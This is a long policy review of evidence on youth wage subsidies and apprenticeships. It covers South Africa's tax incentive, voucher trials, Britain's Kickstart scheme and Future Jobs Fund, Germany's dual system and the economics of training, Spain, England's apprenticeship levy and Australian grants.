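Ebrahim and Pirttilä compared eligible workers with low-paid people aged 30 to 35 and with young people who earned slightly too much to qualify. Using both groups helps separate the effect of the credit from anything else affecting the young or the low-paid at the time. Employment rose by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, although women's employment did increase. Earnings rose by about 2.5%, but that result is not significant under the researchers' more cautious method of calculating the margin of error. They came to the same conclusion about overall employment in the 2025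 journal version of *A policy for the jobless youth in South Africa*. However, the employment estimate in the 2022 paper has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so a gain as large as Sweden's early one is possible.

Researchers who compared firms instead of workers found more positive results. Bhorat, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *The Employment Tax Incentive Scheme in South Africa*, matched firms that claimed the credit with similar firms that did not. They estimated that claiming firms lost between 0.51 and 0.66 jobs for every job lost at the other firms, which implies that the credit saved 35,333 jobs between 2014 and 2016. In an earlier study reviewed in that paper, Rankin and Chatterjee estimated that 55,123 of the 686,402 jobs subsidised in the 2015 tax year existed because of the credit and that the other 92% would have existed anyway.

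These comparisons probably overstate the credit's effect. Budlender and Ebrahim (2021), in *Estimating employment responses to South Africa's Employment Tax Incentive*, point out that firms that claim the credit are much larger and faster-growing than firms that don't. To match a fast-growing claimant, researchers have to pick a non-claimant that also grew quickly before the credit began. Many of these non-claimants had just had an unusually good year, and their growth then fell back to normal, so the credit appears to help claimants even if it does nothing. Budlender and Ebrahim showed that the results changed a lot depending on which years they used to match firms.

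They also explain how both kinds of study could be partly right. If the credit helps a firm to grow, the firm may hire more people over 30 as well as more young people, and a comparison of young workers with older ones would then miss some or all of the gain. Their preferred method, which allows for different growth rates in the two groups of firms, suggests that the credit did raise youth employment at claiming firms, but they conclude that there is not enough evidence to judge its effect. The largest employers are an important gap in the evidence, because firms with more than 1,200 workers receive over half of the money, despite being only 2% of claimants, and very few comparable firms don't claim.

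The credit may have done more for the people it covered than for total employment. Fadiran and others (2025), in *Persistence in employment of youth post-wage subsidy*, followed first-time workers and found that those with subsidised jobs had better prospects later, partly because firms kept them for the two years of the subsidy. But employers chose whom to hire and which workers to claim for, so part of this difference may be due to which workers and firms used the subsidy.

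### Two experiments with vouchers

Random assignment avoids that problem. If researchers hand out wage vouchers by lottery, holders and non-holders should be alike in every other way.

In Jordan, Groh, Krishnan and colleagues gave vouchers to randomly chosen female community college graduates, a group with very high unemployment (*Soft Skills or Hard Cash?*). An employer who hired one of them could claim the equivalent of the minimum wage for up to six months, so a graduate hired at that wage cost the employer nothing in net wages. *Do Wage Subsidies Provide a Stepping-Stone to Employment for Recent College Graduates?* (Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the vouchers raised employment by 38 percentage points while they were valid, but that the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant after they expired. For most of the women who got work because of the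 voucher, six months of experience did not lead to lasting employment.

The South African experiment had a smaller effect, but it lasted. Levinsohn, Rankin and colleagues (2019), in *A youth wage subsidy experiment*, gave randomly chosen young people a temporary voucher that firms could claim if they hired them. A year later, voucher holders were seven percentage points more likely than others to be in wage employment, an increase of roughly a quarter. The gap remained after the vouchers lapsed, and most of those who found work because of the voucher were still employed.

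The two trials differed in too many ways to say why one effect lasted and the other didn't. One plausible reason is the size of the Jordanian subsidy. An employer who gets a worker free can easily hire someone it would never pay for and has a strong reason to let them go when the subsidy ends, whereas a firm that pays part of the wage has to want the worker to some extent from the start. Neither trial shows the harm that vouchers did in Dayton, where they marked their holders as welfare recipients. A voucher for college graduates is unlikely to do that.

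Even the South African result is a poor guide to what a national scheme would do, since employers may have chosen some voucher holders over equally good applicants for jobs that existed anyway. When every low-paid person under 30 qualifies, as under the Employment Tax Incentive, that advantage over other young applicants disappears, and young people as a group gain only if firms expand or hire them instead of older workers. Capacity4dev's *Wage Subsidy* (2025), part of an EU toolkit on youth employment in sub-Saharan Africa, contrasts the trial's modest success with less promising results from the national scheme. Across the seven studies its reviewers pooled, wage subsidies raised employment by less than 3%. It also reports that many employers say they would not use such a subsidy, partly because of the paperwork.

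## Do fully paid temporary jobs help the young people placed in them?

Young people who took a fully paid six-month job under Kickstart, the British government's pandemic jobs scheme, were more likely than similar people to be in work two years later. The official estimate is 11 more people in work for every 100 who took part. The true gain is probably smaller, because employers chose whom to hire and may have picked the most motivated. Kickstart gave employers free workers, as the Jordanian vouchers did, but its effect continued after the subsidy ended.

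### How Kickstart worked

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) launched Kickstart in September 2020, and jobs could start until the end of March 2022. It was for people aged 16 to 24 on Universal Credit whom jobcentre work coaches thought likely to stay unemployed for a long time. The government paid the minimum wage for 25 hours a week for six months, plus the employer's National Insurance and minimum pension contributions. Employers also received up to £1,500 per job for set-up costs, training and help with finding the next job. They had to promise that the job was new and would not replace an existing or planned post or reduce other workers' hours.

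The government budgeted for 250,000 Kickstart jobs, but only 163,000 started. *Employment support* (2021), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, explains the shortfall. The Department for Work and Pensions had expected youth unemployment to surge in October 2020, when the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, was due to end. The government then extended furlough, and two more lockdowns kept many employers closed. By the time Kickstart was growing quickly, in the second half of 2021, the economy had a record number of vacancies.

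DWP accepted that the case for subsidising jobs had weakened, but decided to continue. One reason was that the number of young people who had been on Universal Credit and looking for work for more than a year had almost tripled since the start of the pandemic, to 144,000.

### How DWP measured the effect

A randomised trial of Kickstart would have given the most reliable answer, but DWP ruled one out because it wanted to help as many eligible young people as possible, and a trial would have turned some away by lottery. A lottery is easier to defend when there are more applicants than places, as DWP originally expected. But 60% of employers received too few applications, so a lottery would have left even more jobs empty. DWP also could not compare areas with and without Kickstart, because the scheme opened across Great Britain at the same time.

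DWP's *Kickstart Scheme* (2024) used propensity score matching instead. It covered 83,400 of the about 150,400 people who had started a Kickstart job, leaving out those who were under 19, were outside England, had incomplete records or started before March 2021. It drew its comparison group from young people who were eligible but never started a Kickstart job. Work coaches had referred some of them to Kickstart vacancies.

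The analysts then estimated each person's probability of taking part, called the propensity score, from their age, sex, family situation, region, school results and history of work and benefits. The score reduces dozens of characteristics to one number, so the analysts could compare each participant with people who had a very similar score but did not take part. Before matching, 22% of participants had a degree, compared with 9% of the pool. After matching, the share was 22% in both groups. Adjusting for the small differences in work history that remained changed the result by less than one percentage point.

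Two years after starting, 65% of participants were in work, compared with 54% of the matched group. The gap had been about the same size since the end of the first year. Someone counted as in work if they had any earnings from an employer that month, so the figures include people working only a few hours a week. Only three more participants in every 100 were off Universal Credit than in the matched group, partly because the benefit also tops up low wages.

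Participants with the fewest qualifications appeared to gain most. Kickstart raised employment by 17 percentage points among those with qualifications below the level of good GCSEs (the exams English pupils take at 16). Among graduates, it raised employment by only three points, and 73% of the matched group found work without it. But 46% of the young people surveyed soon after starting had at least A-levels (the exams taken at 18) or an equivalent, so Kickstart gave many of its places to people who were likely to find work anyway.

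### What matching can miss

Matching works only if the analysts have data on everything that affects both who takes part and who later finds work, and these analysts had no direct measure of motivation. If more motivated people were more likely to apply and to impress employers, they would also have been more likely to find work without Kickstart, and the comparison would overstate the scheme's effect.

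DWP repeated the analysis with different comparison groups, and the results varied widely.

| Comparison group | Participants in work after two years | Comparison group in work | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible non-participants (main estimate) | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| Only people referred to Kickstart who did not start | 65% | 59% | 6 |
| Only people never referred | 65% | 44% | 21 |
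| All eligible non-participants, without education data | 65% | 50% | 15 |

People who were referred to a Kickstart job but did not start one are probably the better comparison, since a work coach had judged them suitable. They did much better than people who were never referred, even after matching, and DWP acknowledges that its main estimate may therefore be too high. But some of them did not start because they had found an ordinary job first, which would make the six-point gap too small. The data do not show how many did so.

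The last row shows that leaving out education records raised the estimated effect from 11 points to 15. Leaving out motivation could distort the estimate similarly, although work history captures part of it. DWP's margin of error of half a point either way covers only chance variation between samples, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

Correcting for hidden differences can change a study's conclusion, as it did for an older Swedish subsidy. *Long-Term Effects of Hiring Subsidies for Low-Educated Unemployed Youths* (Albanese, Cockx and Dejemeppe, 2023) reviews the earlier research. One study relied on recorded characteristics and found that the subsidy had no effect on young people's employment. Other researchers corrected for hidden differences and found that it had reduced their employment.

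### Value for money

During the first six months, participants worked 41 fewer days in unsubsidised jobs than the matched group, who were free to look for one from the start. Evaluators call this lock-in. Participants caught up only after a year and a half, and by the end of the second year they were 16 days ahead.

DWP estimated Kickstart's costs and benefits up to that point, for the Exchequer (the government's finances) and for society as a whole. The table gives these estimates in pounds per participant.

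| Item | Exchequer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of Kickstart workers | −4,370 | 0 |
| Start-up payments and the costs they covered | −1,690 | −1,690 |
| Running the scheme | −790 | −790 |
| Benefits saved during the job | +1,660 | 0 |
| Output during the job | 0 | +2,180 |
| Output from later work | 0 | +420 |
| Extra value of money to people on low incomes | 0 | +300 |
| Other costs and savings, including later taxes and benefits | +220 | +10 |
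| Net result | −4,970 | +430 |

The Exchequer got back 27p for each pound it spent, while society gained £1.18. The main reason for the difference is that wages are a cost to the government but income for the young person, so they cancel out for society. Society also gains from the work participants do, whereas the Exchequer gains only through lower benefits and higher taxes. Most of the Exchequer's return came from not paying benefits during the six-month job, and very little from what participants did afterwards.

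The estimate for society depends heavily on the £2,180 of output during the job, which DWP did not measure. It assumed that half the work was additional and that the work was worth what the young people were paid. Society's return falls to 83p if only 30% of the work was additional, and rises to £2.06 if all of it was. The assumption about pay is generous if new workers at first produce work worth less than the minimum wage.

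DWP estimates that, over five years, each £1 spent on Kickstart returns 49p to the Exchequer and £3.15 to society. However, it had data for only two years and projected the rest. Of the 127 extra days of unsubsidised work it estimates participants gain, 110 fall in the projected years. The effect on employment had been stable for more than a year, so it is reasonable to expect some of it to last. But the people who missed out on Kickstart were also gaining experience, and they may catch up.

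DWP tested several less favourable assumptions, but only one at a time. Society's return falls to £2.77 if the effect is a quarter smaller in years four and five, and to £2.47 if a fifth of the later jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. DWP did not test an effect that disappeared soon after the second year, or one that was only six points to begin with. The Exchequer lost money in every scenario, recovering at most 51p per pound.

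### Were the jobs new, and did they last?

DWP checked whether jobs were new when employers applied, but the National Audit Office found that afterwards it investigated only when someone raised a concern. About 70% of the jobs filled by late 2021 had come through intermediaries called gateways, and DWP knew little about how they used the £1,500 payments. The auditors concluded that any final judgement of value for money would depend on an untested assumption about how many of the jobs would not have existed without the scheme. That is still true, because the 2024 study used the same 50% figure as the original business case.

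The research company IFF interviewed employers and young people for DWP's *Kickstart Scheme* (2023) and found mixed evidence on whether the jobs created new work. Some charities and small firms used Kickstart workers for tasks they had never had time or money for. Other employers broke the rules. One used a Kickstart worker to fill a receptionist's post it was about to advertise, and another gave Kickstart workers shifts that would have gone to staff on zero-hours contracts. The interviews do not show how common this was.

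Some employers thought the requirement to create a new job meant inventing new tasks, when they only needed to add a position. As a result, some young people worked alone, with little supervision, on tasks that nobody seemed to need. A job that an employer creates only to meet the rules may teach very little, even if it is additional.

A month after the funding ended, 31% of young people were working for their Kickstart employer, and three months later 27% were. Most of those still there after the first month were doing the same job as before. Employers may have kept workers who had done well, which would be the screening effect, or they may have needed someone in that job all along. About a third of participants left before the six months were up. Of those who left, roughly a fifth did so because they had found another job and a fifth because the employer had ended the placement.

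Few participants got much help finding their next job, even though the £1,500 was partly meant to pay for it. Only 24% reported receiving support with job applications, and 37% with skills such as communication. Many employers and gateways said they had offered this kind of training, so some young people may have turned it down or not recognised it as training.

### The Future Jobs Fund

Kickstart was modelled on the Future Jobs Fund, which the Labour government set up after the financial crisis. The Fund created just over 105,000 jobs between October 2009 and March 2011 and, like Kickstart, paid for six months of work at 25 hours a week. Employers, mostly public bodies or charities, received up to £6,500 per job, and the work had to benefit the local community.

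According to DWP's *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012), participants were 11 percentage points more likely than similar people to be in unsubsidised work two years after starting, and seven points less likely to be on benefits or other government support. The lock-in effect was also similar, with participants spending 45 fewer days in unsubsidised work than the comparison group during the first six months. After two years, they had spent only 12 more days in unsubsidised work than that group.

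*The Future Jobs Fund*, a commentary by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), which reviewed the evaluation's methods, calls this a very large effect for an employment programme. By then, the coalition government that took office in 2010 had closed the fund to new bids, and the prime minister had called it one of the most ineffective jobs schemes there had been. The evaluation also estimated a net benefit to society of about £7,750 per participant and a net cost to the Exchequer of about £3,100, but NIESR did not review that part of the analysis.

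The two schemes had similar results despite running in very different labour markets and using different kinds of employers, which suggests that neither estimate depended on unusual conditions. But DWP evaluated both by comparing participants with similar non-participants, so hidden differences in motivation could have inflated the estimates. The employment records for the Future Jobs Fund were also poor, showing about 22% of participants in work the week before they started, when all of them were claiming benefits.

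### A lottery in New York and an age limit in Belgium

New York City offers teenagers and young adults publicly funded summer jobs, and it has allocated places by lottery because far more people apply than it can take. In *The Effects of Youth Employment* (2016), Alexander Gelber, Adam Isen and Judd Kessler compared lottery winners and losers among applicants from 2005 to 2008. Winners earned more during the year of the job but slightly less over the next three years. They were no more likely to go to college, but they were less likely to go to prison or to die.

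Because a lottery decided who got the jobs, differences in motivation can't explain the results, so this is stronger evidence than the British studies. But the jobs lasted only a few weeks, and many applicants were still at school. A summer job may do little for the career of a 16-year-old going back to school, while six months of work may do much more for a 22-year-old who has been unemployed for a year.

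Under Belgium's Win-Win plan of 2010 and 2011, private employers who hired an unemployed person under 26 without a high school diploma received €1,100 a month, or €1,000 if the person had a diploma but no further qualification. The subsidy covered 41% to 48% of wage costs, so these jobs were not fully subsidized. It lasted two years for people hired in 2010 and one year for those hired in 2011. Older jobseekers had to be unemployed for longer to qualify, and the subsidy for hiring them was smaller.

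Albanese and colleagues compared unemployed people on either side of the subsidy's age limit of 26. They included people whether or not an employer had used the subsidy to hire them, so employers' preference for motivated applicants could not bias the result. Eligibility raised the chance of finding a private-sector job within a year by 10 percentage points.

The longer-term effects depended on education. Over six years, high school graduates spent an extra 2.8 quarters (more than eight months) in private-sector jobs. They spent less time in public-sector jobs and self-employment, so their total time in work did not increase, but they were better paid. People without a diploma had no gains that lasted beyond the subsidy. Near the border with Luxembourg, where jobs were plentiful and better paid, the subsidy had no effect.

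The researchers suggest that the least qualified young people got jobs that taught them too little to raise their pay or prospects. This is hard to reconcile with Kickstart, where people with the fewest qualifications seemed to gain the most. Employers may have learned more from seeing these young people at work for six months because their CVs showed little else. Or the Kickstart estimate may be less reliable for this group. If few people without qualifications get through an interview, those who do may differ greatly from others with the same school record. The Belgian comparison avoids this problem, so its result for the least qualified deserves more weight, even though the subsidy was different.

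### Subsidies compared with training and job-search help

*What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, combined the results of more than 200 studies of employment programmes. On average, programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year after they ended, but the effect grew over the next two or three years. Help with job search worked quickly, but its effect stayed small. Training and subsidised private-sector jobs did less at first and more later. Temporary public-sector jobs did little or nothing for participants at any stage.

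The Future Jobs Fund is an exception to that last finding, since most of its jobs were in the public sector or charities. The programme may have been unusually effective, perhaps because employers had to help participants find their next job, and its effect may also have been overestimated. A lasting gain is less surprising for Kickstart, which mostly used private employers.

*Do youth employment programs improve labor market outcomes?* (Kluve and others, 2019) covers 113 evaluations, all of programmes for young people. Just over a third of the estimates showed a significant improvement in employment or earnings. In poorer countries, training and support for starting a business tended to work best. In rich countries, the type of programme mattered less than how well it was run and whether it suited the participants. The researchers suspect that programmes offering several kinds of help are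 more likely to succeed, and they found signs that following up with each participant makes a difference. Kickstart was meant to combine a job with training and support, but many participants received only the job.

Most of the studies in these reviews measure only the effects on participants. *Macroeconomic Effects of Active Labour Market Policies* (2022) compared whole local labour markets in Germany, and found that wage subsidies raised the employment rate in the long run while training did not. The German subsidies were not limited to young people, so the result may not apply to a scheme like Kickstart. But it suggests that subsidies can compare better with training when effects on non-participants are counted too.

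## Why does Germany's dual system work, and can it be copied?

German employers sign training contracts with nearly half a million people a year without a general government subsidy. An apprentice cost a firm €26,210 on average in the 2022/23 training year, and grants covered only €254 of that, according to *Apprenticeship training or external recruitment of skilled workers* from the federal vocational training institute (BIBB, 2026). Firms recover most of the cost from the work apprentices do, and some of the rest by keeping them on afterwards. Other governments can copy the system's rules, but the conditions that let firms recover their costs are much harder to copy.

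### How the system works

A trainee signs a contract with a firm to learn one of more than 320 recognised occupations, usually over three or three and a half years. They spend three or four days a week at work and the rest at a vocational school. The state pays for the school, and the firm pays the trainee an allowance, which averaged about €970 a month in 2022/23, well below a skilled wage.

Employers' associations and unions negotiate national standards for each occupation, which the federal government issues as regulations. The chambers of commerce and crafts, which firms must join by law, register apprenticeship contracts and organise the final exams. Employers and workers have equal numbers of seats on the examining boards, alongside vocational teachers. Employers anywhere in Germany therefore know what skills a certificate represents.

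That makes it easy for a rival to hire a newly qualified worker. The training firm can't prevent this, because German law voids training-contract clauses that oblige apprentices to stay after they qualify.

### Why firms pay for skills that a rival could use

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that firms in a competitive labour market have no reason to pay for training in skills that other firms can use. Rivals will offer a trained worker a wage equal to what the worker produces, and the firm that did the training has to match it, so it earns nothing on its investment. German apprentices do bear part of the cost through low pay, as this theory predicts, but their firms still lose money on most of them during training.

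Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this in two papers, *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999). What matters to a firm is the gap between what a worker produces and what they are paid. Suppose an untrained worker produces €18 an hour and earns €16, while a trained one produces €26 and earns €21. Training raises the firm's margin from €2 to €5 an hour, or by €4,800 over a year of 1,600 hours. The firm has a reason to pay for training whenever it raises output by more than it raises the wage:

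f′(s) > w′(s)

Here f(s) is the output of a worker with skill s, and w(s) is their wage. Economists call this wage compression.

The cost of changing jobs does not by itself give firms a reason to pay for training. If moving cost every worker the equivalent of €2 an hour, firms could pay everyone €2 less than they produce, but they would earn the same margin on trained and untrained workers and gain nothing from training. The gap between what workers produce and what they are paid has to grow with skill. Collective agreements can have this effect by raising pay at the bottom more than at the top. So can a minimum wage, which stops young workers from paying for their own training through lower wages but may also give firms a reason to pay for it.

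Employers also know more about their own apprentices than other firms do. Other firms suspect that an employer lets its weaker apprentices go, so they offer leavers lower wages, and the employer can then keep good workers for less than they produce. Acemoglu and Pischke tested this on apprentices who left their training firm for compulsory military service. Their firms had not let them go, so other employers had less reason to doubt them. They went on to earn slightly more than apprentices who stayed. If the skills had been useful only at the training firm, the leavers should have earned less.

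### What an apprentice costs and earns

BIBB surveyed 3,207 firms that train, covering 10,797 apprentices. It valued an apprentice's work at what the firm would have paid someone else to do it. If an apprentice works half as fast as a skilled colleague, an hour the apprentice spends on a skilled task is worth half the colleague's hourly pay.

On average, this work was worth €17,870 a year. Grants raised the firm's return to €18,124, or 69% of the cost, leaving a net cost of €8,086. The table shows how the net cost falls over a three-year apprenticeship.

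| Year of training | Gross cost | Return to the firm | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €27,250 | €15,433 | €11,818 |
| Second | €26,339 | €18,764 | €7,575 |
| Third | €27,623 | €24,089 | €3,534 |

Costs vary widely around these averages. About 26% of apprentices made a profit for their firm during the year, while 16% cost it more than €20,000. Firms with their own training workshops spent twice as much per apprentice as firms without, mostly because their apprentices did less productive work.

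A three-year apprenticeship costs a firm about €23,300 net. Hiring a skilled worker from outside costs €13,689 on average, mostly for informal training and slow work while the new person settles in. An apprentice who stays saves the firm that hiring cost, which is 59% of the apprenticeship's net cost. But only 62% of apprentices are still at the firm a year after they finish, so the expected saving is closer to €8,500 per apprentice.

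To break even, the firm would then have to make about €24,000 in other ways from each apprentice who stays. At the €4,800 a year in the example above, that would take five years, and only 36% of former apprentices are still at the firm by then. Half of firms also spend less than €5,700 on outside hiring, well below the average cost.

These figures suggest that the average firm needs some further benefit from training. One such benefit is avoiding long vacancies. Firms took around four months to fill skilled posts in 2022/23, and BIBB's estimates of hiring costs leave out the orders that firms lose while a post is empty. Fewer than 10% of training firms were dissatisfied with the balance of costs and benefits, although unhappy firms may already have stopped training.

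The share of German firms that train apprentices fell from 24.1% in 2007 to 18.9% in 2022, and most of the decline was among firms with fewer than ten employees. Their net cost per apprentice rose by 77% over that period, after inflation.

### A faster start, but perhaps a weaker finish

Youth unemployment in Germany has been less than half the EU average in recent years. The dual system is probably part of the reason, since most apprentices move straight into a job at the firm that trained them. But adult unemployment is also low in Germany, and official statistics count apprentices as employed, which directly lowers the youth rate.

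The early advantage may become a disadvantage later in life. Eric Hanushek, Guido Schwerdt, Ludger Woessmann and Lei Zhang studied 11 countries in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017). Young people with vocational education were more likely to be in work than those with general education, but this advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, including Germany. The researchers argue that occupational skills are useful immediately but lose value as technology changes, while general education makes it easier to learn something new.

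They compare how the employment gap between the two groups changes with age, assuming that the kinds of people who choose each route have not changed across generations. This is a strong assumption, because someone aged 55 in the survey had trained some 35 years earlier, when far fewer people went to university. The researchers found the same pattern among Austrians who lost their jobs when plants closed, which makes it less likely that hidden differences between the groups explain the result. In 2017, Franziska Hampf and Woessmann confirmed the pattern with a newer international survey.

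By contrast, *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (Silliman and Virtanen, 2022) compared Finnish applicants who narrowly got into a vocational track with those who narrowly missed out. Admission raised yearly income by about 7% at age 31, and the gain showed no sign of fading. This comparison is more convincing because the two groups were nearly identical, but it follows people only into their thirties, so it can't rule out a loss at 50. Finnish vocational education also takes place mostly in schools, unlike Germany's dual system.

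None of these studies suggests that a young person who would otherwise get no qualification should turn down an apprenticeship. The trade-off matters more for someone choosing between an apprenticeship and a general education they would probably complete.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The dual system has been doing poorly in recent years. BIBB (2026) reported in May that firms and trainees signed 476,000 new contracts in 2025, 2.1% fewer than in 2024, and that the number of applicants with neither a training place nor an alternative rose by 28% to 39,900, the highest since 2007. The number of places on offer fell by 4.6% while demand rose by 0.7%.

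The apprenticeship market weakened further in 2026. The federal employment agency's yearly review, *Ausbildungsmarktbilanz 2025/26* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026), counted 453,000 training places reported by firms, down 31,000. By the end of September, 46,000 registered applicants had found nothing and 48,000 places were still empty. Many of the empty places were in food production, construction, restaurants and lorry driving, jobs that applicants may not want or live near. Only 40% of registered applicants had started an apprenticeship, the lowest share since reunification in 1990.

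Since August 2024, Germany's training guarantee has entitled young people to publicly funded training outside a firm if they have looked for an apprenticeship without success in an area with too few places. They can earn a qualification this way, but they lose the main advantage of the dual system, which is that an employer sees them work and may keep them. BIBB's president, Friedrich Hubert Esser, wants partial qualifications for people under 25 who have not gained a full one through the guarantee. Among Germans aged 20 to 34, 18.8% have no vocational qualification or degree.

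The employment agency blames the weak economy for the fall in apprenticeship places, which is plausible, but training does not always follow the business cycle. *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle* (2026) cites research that found no significant effect of the cycle on German apprenticeship contracts between 1999 and 2012. BIBB cites other studies in which firms do train less when they expect a downturn. If the cycle still had no significant effect, the current decline would need another explanation.

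### Is AI reducing the number of places?

There is little direct evidence that AI is reducing apprenticeships in Germany. IT specialist fell from the second most common training occupation among men in 2024 to the fourth in 2025, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Duale Berufsausbildung 2025*. AI can do much of a junior programmer's work, so IT is where one would expect an early effect. But a one-year fall in one occupation's ranking could also come from weak demand for IT services. New training contracts in industry and commerce, the sector that includes most office and IT training, fell by 4.6% in 2025, while the other sectors together gained a little. But industry and commerce also includes factories, which have been struggling for other reasons.

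German research on AI has looked mainly at jobs, not training places. The ifo Institute's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reports that employment of young entrants is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI but stable overall. Ketheeswaran's *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger* (2026) describes the effect on younger workers as growing but still small. If firms need fewer newly qualified workers, they will have less reason to train them, but the number of training contracts might not reflect this for several years.

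AI could also make each apprentice more expensive. Simple tasks account for €7,045 of the value of an apprentice's yearly work. If AI took over half of them and the firm found nothing else useful for the apprentice to do in that time, the net cost would rise from about €8,100 to €11,600. Much of this work is physical, so the effect would be smaller in a bakery than in an insurance office. Between 2017/18 and 2022/23, the time apprentices spent on skilled tasks rose from 50 to 65 days a year, while simple tasks fell from 45 days to 38. AI is unlikely to have caused this shift, because only 7% of firms used it in 2023, though the share had risen to 17% by 2025.

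The content of training is changing faster than the number of training places. Risius and Hornickel (2026) found in *KI in der Ausbildung bereits häufig im Einsatz* that three in four trainers already teach about AI or use it to teach.

### What happened when Spain tried

In 2012, when more than half of young Spaniards in the labour force were unemployed, Spain's government created a dual track in vocational education. A few weeks later, it signed an agreement in Berlin with Germany and five other countries to cooperate on vocational training. Trainees on the Spanish track had to spend at least a third of their hours at a firm, but many received a grant instead of an employment contract.

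The track seems to have helped those who took it. Samuel Bentolila, Antonio Cabrales and Marcel Jansen found that, in the Madrid region, graduates of dual courses worked more days and earned more soon after finishing than graduates of school-based courses. But few students could take it, and by the end of the decade it had fewer than one in 20 of Spain's vocational students. Most Spanish firms are very small, and the country had no network of chambers and unions with experience of running exams and setting standards together. A law passed in 2022 requires all vocational students to spend at least a quarter of their course in a firm, far less than German apprentices spend.

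Training costs for the same occupation can differ greatly between countries. The Gatsby Foundation (2025), a British charity, published a study that used BIBB's method to compare the cost of training chefs at hotels in Germany, Austria and England. The same company owned the hotels, so differences in management should matter less. FE News reported that training a chef cost the English hotel more than £33,000 net and the German hotel under £5,000, while the Austrian hotel made £2,400. These figures are only indicative because the study covered one hotel in each country. But a gap of £28,000 would discourage most English employers, whatever the quality of the standards and exams.

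Switzerland may be a better model than Germany for countries where people change jobs often. About 71% of Swiss apprenticeships bring the firm a net gain by the end of training, according to the Swiss vocational training university, EHB (2025). A firm that has made its money back loses little if the apprentice leaves, whereas most German firms need at least some of them to stay. In Acemoglu and Pischke's 1998 model, firms train a lot when workers rarely quit, because they can then profit from the training, and train little when workers quit often. The same country could settle into either pattern. A government can write the training contract and the exam rules in a year or two, but it can't easily make workers stay.

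## Do apprenticeship levies and grants create more places for young people?

Grants that covered much of an apprentice's first-year wage raised the number of apprenticeships in Australia and France. But some of the extra places went to people who already worked for the employer, or to degree students who would probably have found work anyway. A smaller discount in Italy made no difference. Britain's levy doesn't pay wages, and about half of England's apprenticeship budget goes to people aged 25 and over.

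### How the British levy works

Since April 2017, large British employers have paid the Apprenticeship Levy, which is 0.5% of their pay bill, minus a £15,000 allowance. A firm with a pay bill of £10 million pays £35,000 a year. In England the money goes into the firm's own training account, and the firm loses any money it leaves unspent for too long. If the account runs out, the firm pays part of the cost of further training, as Cominetti and colleagues explain. Employers with a pay bill of £3 million or less owe nothing but can reserve funding from the government, which can pause reservations if spending runs too high.

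The firm owes the levy whether or not it trains anyone. Until its account is empty, its only training expenses are wages and staff time. Suppose a retailer has £35,000 in its account and could either hire two 18-year-olds or put two of its supervisors on a management apprenticeship. The 18-year-olds need wages and close attention, and they may leave. The supervisors are already on the payroll, so the retailer mainly loses the time they spend training. If it already runs a management course, it can turn the course into an apprenticeship and charge it to the account. This adds two apprentices but no jobs, and possibly no training. In 2019 the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, raised concerns that some employers had turned existing training into apprenticeships.

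It is hard to say how common relabelling is. In 2023, 79% of apprentices aged 25 and over already worked for their employer before they started, compared with 32% of younger apprentices, so most adult apprenticeships bring nobody new into the firm. The 79% doesn't measure relabelling, though, because some of these older apprentices will have learned skills that their employer would not otherwise have paid for.

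### Who starts apprenticeships in England

The shift towards older apprentices began before the levy. England opened publicly funded apprenticeships to people aged 25 and over in the mid-to-late 2000s, and this age group accounted for three-quarters of the growth in starts between 2009/10 and 2014/15. They made up a third of starts over that decade. In the following decade, mostly under the levy, they made up 47%, while the number of starters under 25 fell. Adults also moved towards longer and more expensive courses. People aged 25 and over accounted for 69% of levy-funded starts at higher level (above A-level standard).

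Every large employer began paying the levy at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many young people would have started apprenticeships without it. But there is no sign in the figures that it created more places for them.

The government announced in 2024 that a Growth and Skills Levy would replace the Apprenticeship Levy. The rate and the £3 million threshold are the same, but since January 2026 employers can't use the money for master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over. In September the government also planned to stop funding 16 types of apprenticeship that neither focused on young people nor fitted its industrial strategy. Together, these courses accounted for 19% of starts in 2024/25, and 84% of the people on them were over 25.

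Cominetti and colleagues estimate that 44% of apprenticeships will still go to people aged 25 and over, most of whom already work for the employer. Their figures imply that the share was about 52% before the changes. The estimate removes the courses that lost funding but doesn't account for employers moving adult staff onto other apprenticeships, which could make the share higher.

They also estimate that the government spends £1.55 billion a year on apprentices aged 25 and over, half of England's £3.1 billion apprenticeship budget for 2025/26. This assumes that older apprentices still receive the same share of spending as in 2023/24. They would reserve the whole budget for people under 25, and calculate that the £1.55 billion could pay for 145,000 more young apprentices to complete their training, including £2,000 for each employer.

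There is a good case for moving the money from adults to young people. The Department for Education estimates that each £1 spent on apprenticeships at or below A-level standard brings £13 to £15 of benefits for people aged 19 to 23, but £7 for those aged 24 and over. England also has too few places for the young people who want them. In 2020/21, 142,000 people under 25 applied for 47,000 vacancies on the government's apprenticeship website. But adults who need to retrain would lose a source of funding, and Cominetti and colleagues accept that this could matter more if AI changes many jobs.

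But a firm that can no longer train its supervisors with levy money won't necessarily hire a teenager instead, because it would still have to pay the teenager's wages. Cominetti and colleagues therefore want large firms to receive the £2,000 payment that smaller firms get for apprentices under 25. Several other countries have tried paying employers, with very different results.

### Australia's pandemic wage subsidies

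In October 2020, Australia began paying half of a new apprentice's wages for the first year, up to A$28,000. The government later added 10% of wages in the second year and 5% in the third. Employers could claim for apprentices who started by the end of June 2022, in any occupation, including office and shop work.

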